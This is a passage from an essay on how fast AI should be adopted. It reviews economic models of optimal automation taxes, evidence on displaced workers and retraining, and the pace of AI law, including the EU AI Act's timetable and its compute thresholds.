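When the machine's productivity rises from 1 to 1.25, the wage falls to 0.80, but with a 10 per cent tax on the machine it falls only to 0.88. The tax also makes firms use fewer machines. A small tax discourages only the uses that barely saved money, so the lost output is small compared with the help to people whose incomes have dropped. As workers leave the islands, fewer people benefit from the tax, and the best tax falls to zero.

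Lehr and Restrepo fitted this model to the automation of routine American jobs from the mid-1980s, and separately to competition from Chinese imports from 1991. To match the observed income losses from automation, they had to assume that only 2.7 per cent of workers leave routine jobs each year. The number of workers in these jobs falls by another 2 per cent a year because new generations start work elsewhere, so it takes about 15 years to halve in the model.

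The best early tax is 7 to 16 per cent on automation and 6 to 15 per cent on Chinese imports, depending on how well households can save, borrow and share risks. The paper's introduction gives narrower ranges for roughly the first decade, with 7.5 to 10 per cent on automation and 5 to 10 per cent on imports. If workers can save, the best policy delays the change completely for four or five years so that they can build up savings and begin to move.

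They also applied the model to Colombia, which removed most of its trade barriers in the two years from 1990. In the model, the best reform would have been slower, with tariffs still at a quarter of their original level in 2000. The sudden reform would have been best only if about 20 per cent of workers changed industries each year, but the estimated rate was 3 per cent.

These results concern the use of a technology, and Lehr and Restrepo reach a different conclusion about its invention. In their model, making the technology improve 50 per cent more slowly reduced welfare by 0.42 per cent for automation and 0.05 per cent for Chinese imports, even without taxes. Unlike slower invention, a tax raises revenue and leaves the better technology available. With the best taxes, faster invention always raises welfare in the model, because the government can use taxes to slow adoption as much as it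 likes. The model therefore does not support slowing the training of new AI systems, but it leaves out the dangers that usually motivate calls to do so.

### Workers who can't borrow

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the government slows automation because it cares about people who lose out. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that slowing automation can make sense even for a government that doesn't care about equality. In its model, displaced workers wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and earn less in the new occupation because some of their skills don't transfer. They can also borrow little or nothing.

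When automation displaces a worker, her income falls and later partly recovers. She would like to borrow against the later income, but no bank will lend to her, so $1,000 this year is worth more to her than the market interest rate implies. Firms use that rate to decide when to automate. They automate too much because they don't take into account that automating early cuts workers' pay in the years when workers can least afford it.

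Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to American wages since 1980. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years, and the best policy stretches this to 22. The tax that achieves it starts at about 5 per cent, rises to about 7 per cent over a decade and is roughly zero by year 25. Both papers also calculate who gains and loses from the best tax on automation, measured as an equivalent change in consumption:

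| Group | Lehr and Restrepo | Beraja and Zorzi |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose jobs the machines take over | +2 to +4 percentage points | +0.80% |
| Other current workers | −1 to −2 percentage points | −0.19% |
| Later generations | Not reported separately | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | Not reported | +0.20% |

The overall gain is small because the automation in the data was slow. In other runs of the model, Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when the wage gap between the two groups opened faster than it had in reality. This result is the most direct evidence in these papers that faster automation strengthens the case for slowing it. But Beraja and Zorzi also point out that AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid, skilled workers, who can borrow more easily, so this reason for a tax is weaker for them, however fast the change.

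Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, find that inequality is a reason to tax robots, but that the best tax may shrink as automation deepens and inequality rises.

### Waiting to learn about the danger

Both of those models assume that everyone knows what the technology does. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a new technology that may have seriously harmful uses. It can replace an old technology in every sector and improves faster than the old one. Any harmful uses would become known at an unpredictable time, and some sectors that had adopted the technology would then be unable to switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so waiting to adopt the technology has value.

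For a sector where the new technology has no special advantage, and where its damage would outweigh its output, switching is worthwhile if:

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the sector's immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that the danger exists, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing danger would become apparent, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss if that happens. It depends on δ, the damage per unit of new output, on the growth rates g_N and g_O, and on ρ, the rate at which society discounts the future.

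In the paper's example, the discount rate (ρ) is 4 per cent. If the new technology's growth rate (g_N) is 2.6 per cent a year, 1 ÷ (ρ − g_N) is about 71. If it is 3.8 per cent, the result is 500, so the damage from being stuck with the technology counts seven times as much relative to current output. Faster growth also increases the sector's gain from switching, but in the long run the larger potential loss outweighs the larger gain.

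Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability that the technology is dangerous. This falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. But when damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption. Whether faster growth calls for slower adoption therefore depends on how bad the worst uses are, which is also what people disagree about most.

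The exact figures deserve little weight. Part of the difference between 40 and 60 years comes from choosing a growth rate so close to the discount rate. The model breaks down if growth reaches the discount rate, so it can't describe an economic explosion. The assumption about learning matters more. In the model, the danger is a fixed property of the technology, and society learns about it just by waiting. But AI models change every few months, so a safe year with current models is only weak evidence about next year's. If people discover dangers mainly by using a technology, a little early use may teach them more than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility to future work, and add that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

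A strong reason not to leave the speed of adoption to firms is that a firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Taxes could correct this if governments knew the likely damage in each sector. A cruder policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked low enough, and let the others use it.

### The case for compensation instead

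Slowing a useful technology does some harm even when the slowdown achieves its purpose. If a technology will eventually raise output by 10 per cent and every stage of its adoption comes a year late, society loses a tenth of one year's output. If the technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, the delay leaves output permanently lower than it would have been. Delay also harms people whom later growth can't help, such as patients who die before a new treatment arrives.

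Paying the people who lose out might therefore be better than slowing the change. Lehr and Restrepo agree in principle, since their argument for a tax no longer holds if the government can direct payments to disrupted workers. Beraja and Zorzi's argument also fails if transfers can fully make up for workers' inability to borrow.

Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to give displaced workers an average of $19,116 each, or about three and a half months of average pay, to help them as much as the best tax on automation does. The total, roughly $1.1 trillion, is about 40 times the long-run cost of the existing American programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Beraja and Zorzi see this expense as a reason to slow automation. But much of that money would move from some people to others rather than being lost, whereas slower automation reduces total output. The loss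 from the transfers depends on how much damage the taxes that fund them do.

Finding the workers harmed by the technology may be the harder problem. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that payments from the trade programme rose by less than one cent for every dollar of labour income that workers lost to trade. A government could instead help everyone with a low income, but much of that money would go to people whose jobs the technology didn't affect.

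A tax on automation poses a further problem for a slow government, because the models start the tax as soon as the change begins. A legislature that takes five years to pass one misses the whole period in which Lehr and Restrepo's best policy would have delayed automation. Compensation can still reach people afterwards, but by then they may have lost their homes or given up on retraining. Neither paper's compensation would work against the kind of disaster Acemoglu and Lensman describe, because paying the victims doesn't remove a harmful technology that society can no longer stop using.

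## Whether workers can move as fast as jobs change

Taxes on automation and payments to displaced workers matter less if people can leave a shrinking occupation before they are laid off. Some can, because people leave every occupation each year and employers can cut jobs by not replacing them. The rest have to find other work, and their prospects depend on how many others are looking at the same time.

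### How an occupation shrinks

Employment adjusts in several ways, and these are rough times for each:

| Channel | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Fewer entrants | Hiring can stop at once, but the workforce then shrinks only as fast as people leave |
| Retirement | About 2 per cent of workers a year, if careers last 45 years |
| Changing jobs | Weeks or months of searching, and longer in a recession |
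| Moving home | Months, though many people never move |
| Retraining | A few months to several years |
| New kinds of work | Years to decades |

Reduced hiring and retirement cost nobody in the occupation a job. They can absorb a fall in demand only up to the exit rate, the share of workers who leave each year for any reason. If demand for workers falls by d per cent a year, the exit rate is e per cent, and d is larger than e, then:

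share of lost jobs that end in layoffs = 1 − e ÷ d

Exit rates differ enormously. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, cite internal memos from the American telephone company AT&T that put turnover among its operators at up to 40 per cent a year. At the other extreme, routine jobs in Lehr and Restrepo's model lose about 4.7 per cent of their workers a year. That figure covers a whole class of jobs, so a single occupation probably loses people faster. The table uses both rates, plus an assumed 15 per cent, for an occupation that starts with 1,000 workers:

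| Yearly fall in demand | Jobs lost in five years | Layoffs at 4.7% exit | Layoffs at 15% exit | Layoffs at 40% exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 226 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 410 | 217 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 672 | 514 | 168 | 0 |
| 40% | 922 | 814 | 576 | 0 |

At the lowest exit rate, if demand falls by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, lost jobs rise by about two thirds but layoffs more than double. At an exit rate of 15 per cent, the same change raises layoffs from zero to 168.

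The exit rate can also fall when more workers need to change occupations. People quit mostly because they have a better job to go to, so if AI reduces demand in several occupations at once, fewer workers will leave those occupations voluntarily.

When an occupation shrinks without layoffs, the people trying to enter it are hurt most. An occupation of 1,000 people with a 15 per cent annual exit rate has to hire 150 a year to stay the same size. If demand falls by 5 per cent in a year, it hires only 100, so new entrants find a third fewer openings while existing workers barely notice. We should therefore expect the first signs of trouble among young workers.

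### The telephone operators

In 1920 about 2 per cent of working American women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T then began installing equipment that let callers dial for themselves. Preparing an exchange usually took two to three years, but switching it over took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross studied about 2,850 smaller cities, 261 of which switched by 1940. They found that the number of young women working as operators dropped by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a city switched.

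Because turnover was high, time to prepare for the switch reduced layoffs. Suppose an exchange has 1,000 operators, will need only 200 after the switch, and loses 40 per cent of them a year. Two years after the decision, 360 of the original operators remain, so 160 must be laid off, along with any temporary replacements. After three years, only 16 of the original operators must be laid off. If only 4.7 per cent left each year, 908 would remain after two years and 708 would lose their jobs.

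Feigenbaum and Gross followed more than 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace women whose names changed when they married. They compared each operator with similar working women from her neighbourhood, in cities that switched to dial service and cities that didn't. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those who did work, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points.

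Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it, often as secretaries or in food service, and there is no sign that their wages fell. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work that appeared because workers were available to do it.

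This is encouraging evidence about sudden automation, but the change was sudden only within each city. Nationally, 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the last exchanges switched in 1978. Automation also affected one occupation while demand for office workers was growing strongly. In cities that depended on manufacturing, and during the Great Depression, new work was much less likely to make up for the lost jobs. If AI took over secretarial, customer service and programming jobs in the same few years, displaced workers would have fewer growing occupations to move into.

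Today's workers and retraining programmes have adapted to an unusually calm labour market. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) measured how much the mix of American occupations changed in each period since 1880, and found the least disruption between 1990 and 2017.

### When many people lose their jobs at once

The standard study of layoffs is Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). It used quarterly records from 1974 to 1986 to follow Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during large job cuts. About three years before they left, their earnings began to fall behind those of similar workers who kept their jobs. More than five years after leaving, they still earned about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise.

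These people's main problem was probably losing their seniority and having skills that other employers didn't value, rather than a long job search, since most of them found work again. Extra years in the labour market didn't make up for those losses. It is therefore important to slow a decline before it causes layoffs, not just to help people afterwards.

Pennsylvania was also in a deep recession for part of the period, which made the losses worse. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that men who lost jobs they had held for several years in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following two decades if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8 per cent. Faster change that puts more people out of work at once could therefore also increase the loss to each of them.

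Autor, Dorn and Hanson's *The China Syndrome* (2013) studied places instead of individuals. It divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and measured how much the industries in each competed with Chinese imports from 1990 to 2007. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of changes in American demand, it used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The imports explained roughly a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment.

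Economists had expected workers to move to other industries or regions within a few years. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the same three economists found that the places worst affected by Chinese competition still had lower employment rates in 2019, even though that competition had levelled off around 2010.

*Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, used records of individual workers to explain why. The number of jobs in affected places recovered after 2010, but mostly because young people and immigrants took their first American jobs there, often in health care, education or shops. Few former manufacturing workers moved into those jobs, and people became less likely to move away. Much of the adjustment was therefore generational, as it had been for the telephone operators.

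More computing power doesn't make a new generation of workers arrive sooner. If places adjust mainly through new workers, a change that takes ten years will leave most existing workers behind, even if employment figures look healthy twenty years later.

### Young workers in 2026

The best data on AI's effects come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these data to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and split them into five groups.

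They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

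The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Separations fell at least as much in the exposed occupations as in the others. So far, this looks like a case where demand for an occupation falls more slowly than workers leave it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in base pay, so the change would not have been visible in data on wages and layoffs alone.

The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the model does a task for someone or helps them do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude usually did the task, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of such use. The effect shrank steadily with age. There was no such association for use that helped people do their tasks, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where that use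 was common.

### Remote work and other explanations

Occupations exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, and remote work has also changed office jobs since 2020. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely. In their data, which come from online professional profiles and job advertisements, controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and the decline.

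Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They tested several explanations by comparing employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

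| Adjusted for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Remote work therefore explains only a small part of the gap in these data, while education accounts for half of it. The education result is hard to interpret. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, which would hurt them with or without AI. But AI may also be particularly good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

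The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some later decline was likely. Their relative employment has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, of which 13 reversed the earlier gain and 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, mentions similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022, but ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of that year.

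The most serious doubt is whether the gap is as large nationally. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points and may have been zero. The payroll sample includes few very small firms, and young people may have found jobs at the ones it misses. The gap is hard to dismiss because it has kept growing for three and a half years, but as the paper stresses, that doesn't prove AI caused it.

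### Who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to estimate how well people would manage if AI took their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, which cover 96 per cent of American workers, for adaptive capacity. According to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, the score combines workers' savings, age, the density of the local labour market and how well their skills transfer to other jobs.

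Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. This makes sense because exposed jobs are often well-paid office jobs in cities. Another 6.1 million have low capacity, so an aid programme for them would need to reach only about one in six of the most exposed workers.

These scores describe how a worker would manage if she lost her job while the rest of the economy stayed roughly the same. That may be a fair description of slow change, but fast change could reduce several parts of her capacity at once. An accountant's skills may transfer well to financial analysis, but that won't help much if AI takes over financial analysis in the same year. A dense labour market also contains many other displaced accountants. Savings keep their value, but they have to last longer if finding work takes longer. I would therefore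 treat the figure of 26.5 million as an upper estimate if automation is rapid.

### Whether retraining pays back in time

Retraining programmes have a mixed record. In a trial for the US Department of Labor, Fortson and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned people who came to public job centres in 28 areas to different levels of help. The offer of government-funded training had no detectable effect on earnings over the next 30 months. However, many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, and 30 months is a short time to recover the income lost during a course.

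Programmes that train people for jobs that local employers want to fill have done better. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that each raised earnings by more than 10 per cent, and the best by over 30 per cent. But these programmes select their applicants carefully and take mostly low-paid workers, so they may not work as well for a 50-year-old who has just lost a professional job.

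Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is the most relevant evidence on displaced workers. It compared applicants to the American trade adjustment programme whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones, which is close to random assignment. Those approved gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained and were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. By then, however, they were earning no more per year than people who hadn't been approved, so training can lose its value within a decade even without AI.

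AI could shorten that period. Suppose a displaced worker can either take a job at $32,000 a year now or spend a year on a course that costs $8,000 and leads to a job at $44,000. The course costs her $40,000 in total, including the wages she gives up, and raises her pay by $12,000 a year:

payback period = $40,000 ÷ $12,000 = 3.3 years of work

She breaks even about four years and four months after starting the course. If AI gradually takes over the new skill as well, her extra pay shrinks and she needs longer:

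| Yearly fall in her extra pay | Years of work to break even | Most she can ever gain in extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | No limit |
| 10% | 3.8 | $120,000 |
| 20% | 4.9 | $60,000 |
| 30% | Never | $40,000 |
| 40% | Never | $30,000 |

Retraining is no longer worth the money once her extra pay falls by 30 per cent a year, which is 1 divided by the payback period in years. A shorter course can be worth taking even if the extra pay falls faster. Suppose three months of training cost her $10,000 in fees and lost wages and raise her pay by $6,000 a year. She would break even in 20 months if the raise held steady, and the course is worth taking as long as the raise shrinks by less than 60 per cent a year.

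Skills may also lose their value all at once. If there is a 20 per cent chance at the end of each year that AI takes over her new job, the average return on the longer course is the same as in the table, and still positive. But she breaks even only if she still has the job in the fourth year, and the chance of that is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. Nearly half of the people who take the course would lose money. Many will refuse the risk, especially if they can't borrow.

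Public funding reduces what a worker pays for retraining, but society still loses if the skill becomes obsolete before its benefits exceed the cost. Uncertainty about how long a skill will stay useful favours short courses, training on the job, and skills that many occupations use. It also favours paying people a living allowance directly, since they can still use the money if a particular skill loses its value. Retraining is still worthwhile when jobs change at a moderate speed, but less and less of it can be two-year courses for a single occupation.

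### A race between automation and capital

Rapid automation could lower wages even if everyone could learn a new job instantly. Korinek and Suh (2024) show this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (AI that can do every task people can), using a model that divides all work into small tasks. In the model, machines can do tasks up to a certain complexity, and that limit rises every year. People and capital (machines, buildings and computers) are equally good at the automated tasks, but only people can do the rest.

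Labour earns more than capital as long as:

K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

When machines can do half of all tasks, workers keep their wage advantage over machines if there is at least as much capital as labour. At 90 per cent, there must be at least nine times as much capital as labour, and at 99 per cent, at least 99 times as much. With less capital than this, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some go back to tasks that machines can do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

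The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and 61 per cent of tasks automated. With no new investment, wages would reach that minimum once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks. But automation also makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or investment grows faster.

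If some tasks always remain for people, the long-run result depends on how fast the share of unautomated tasks shrinks. Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameters give:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| 18% | None |
| More than 18% | Wages fall to the return on capital and stay there |

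Workers gain from faster automation up to a rate of 9 per cent a year. Above that, each further increase slows their wage growth, although machines would eventually do almost every task at any of these rates.

The thresholds depend on the model's parameters, including the assumption that capital is productive enough to support growth of 18 per cent a year, so they aren't forecasts. In a version where land or minerals are scarce, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even when automation is slow. The model also ignores every cost of changing jobs, so it leaves out most of the harm found in studies of layoffs. Its main lesson is that wages can fall because automation is too fast, even if machines never take over all work, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes the same point in plainer terms.

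Korinek and Suh also simulate a rise to full automation. If it takes 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Wages end up at the same level in both cases, so a slower change gives workers more time but doesn't protect their pay in the long run.

In another simulation, AI automates many tasks within a few years but some tasks remain out of reach. Wages collapse early on, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up for labour to become scarce again. Everyone in the model also earns income from capital. Someone who lives on wages alone would need savings or public support until wages recovered.

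## Whether law can keep up

Governments would need legislation to support people until wages recover, tax automation, or set most rules about dangerous models. Laws often take years to pass, while AI models change every few months. Lawyers call this mismatch the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar known for his work on it, says regulators end up applying outdated rules to some new activities and having no rules for others.

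### Too early or too late

Passing laws sooner is only a partial answer, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge gave in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, people and firms have built their work around the technology.

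The European Union (EU) ran into the first difficulty with its AI Act. The April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or lending, and set no duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later and had no single intended use, so lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Lawmakers can know little about the newest AI model while many users already depend on the previous one. Slow adoption eases the problem of dependence, because most American firms had not adopted AI by mid-2026 and could still adapt to new rules fairly cheaply.

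People disagree about what Collingridge's dilemma implies. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a call to regulate AI "early and often" and criticises this approach. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. Collingridge himself looked for ways to keep decisions reversible. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes. He also preferred many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Leading AI models depend on that kind of infrastructure, but legislatures can still make their own rules easier to revise.

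### The EU's timetable

The AI Act takes more than seven years to go from draft to full effect:

| Step | Date | Months since the draft | Models that appeared since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft published | April 2021 | 0 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 32 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 39 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 | o1 |
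| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 79 | GPT-6 Astra so far |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 87 | Not yet known |

If the best ECI score keeps rising at its recent rate, it will go from 166, GPT-6 Astra's score, to roughly 183 when the duties for high-risk uses begin and 193 when the duties for regulated products begin.

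The last two steps were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. Lawmakers had already decided what to require, but the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both steps.

The postponement took just over eight months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and its entry into force to 27 July 2026. So the EU can change a law much faster than it wrote the original, at least when a deadline is close and companies want more time.

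From 2 December 2026, the same amendment banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on how to apply the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The EU could act quickly partly because it left some questions of interpretation until later.

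The Commission had wanted the starting dates for high-risk duties to depend on when the supporting standards were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text fixed the dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, which they couldn't have done with dates tied to readiness, but fixed dates don't adjust to delays, so the duties may begin before the standards are ready.

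According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Fast technical progress could make this exemption less important, since a company that keeps redesigning its product will soon lose it.

The EU's AI Office began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models soon after it gained the power to do so. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after receiving these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But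 its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Three American states

American states have passed narrower laws in less time:

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Takes effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, safety duties for leading developers (SB 53) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
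| New York, safety duties for leading developers (RAISE Act) | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois, discrimination by AI in employment (HB 3773) | February 2023 | August 2024 | January 2026 | 34 months |

California's process took longer than its figure suggests. Much of the debate took place before SB 53 was introduced, over an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months, about as long as New York. SB 53 also requires less than the vetoed bill did. It mainly requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage severe risks, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

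In each state, the legislature set aside part of the time for people to prepare. This period lasted three months in California, 12 in New York and almost 17 in Illinois. Preparation makes compliance more likely, but the law protects nobody until that period ends.

### How a computation threshold goes out of date

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

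Suppose an ability needs exactly 10^25 operations when lawmakers choose the threshold, and algorithmic efficiency then improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the ability needs:

computation = 10^25 ÷ g^t

| Years since the threshold was chosen | Efficiency improves 3× a year | Efficiency improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
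| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, so the last row corresponds to December 2026. By then, a developer could reach the same ability with about 4 per cent of the threshold at the slower rate, or 0.1 per cent at the faster one. This is catch-up progress, and some estimates of it are higher than 10×.

The model might also be exempt from the Act's lighter duties. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025). The compute needed for the ability in the example would fall to that threshold in two years if algorithms improve 10× a year, or in a little over four years at 3× a year.

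The threshold has other gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's rule counts only training computation, although models can also do better by using more computation when they answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says regulators have no independent technical way to check the training figures companies report, or to find out whether a developer stayed below the threshold by distilling a larger model.

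### If the frontier is the target

A fixed compute threshold loses much less of its value if it is meant to cover only the most capable models at any given time. These models still come from the largest training runs, which have been growing about 5× a year. Better algorithms let other developers match last year's best models using less compute than the threshold, but training this year's best models still takes more.

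The threshold then covers too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 public models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025. By projecting how much computation developers would use in total and how they would divide it among models of different sizes, they forecast 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median would mean more than four models for each person in the 36-person evaluation unit. Some of these models may never reach the European market, but the forecast also leaves out modified versions of existing models, which may count separately.

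Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median estimate was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

A threshold that follows the frontier has to rise, while one that keeps covering a particular ability has to fall. Starting from 10^25, they would be far apart after three years:

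| Aim | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|
| Follow the largest training runs, growing 5× a year | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Keep covering the original ability, with efficiency growing 3× a year | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Keep covering the original ability, with efficiency growing 10× a year | 10^22 |

The first figure is more than 3,000 times the second and 125,000 times the third, so no single threshold can serve both aims. A rising threshold makes sense for dangers that appear first in the most capable models. But the threshold would have to fall to address the risk that criminals could misuse an ability once it becomes cheap, and the law might eventually cover thousands of small developers. Even then, it wouldn't stop a group that trained a model in secret.

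### How the Commission can change the threshold

The Act's consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements as a possible reason. The Commission makes these amendments through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt without a new law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from each member state and then adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. In six months, efficiency improves 1.7× if the yearly rate is 3×, and 3.2× if it is 10×, so the waiting period does fairly little harm.

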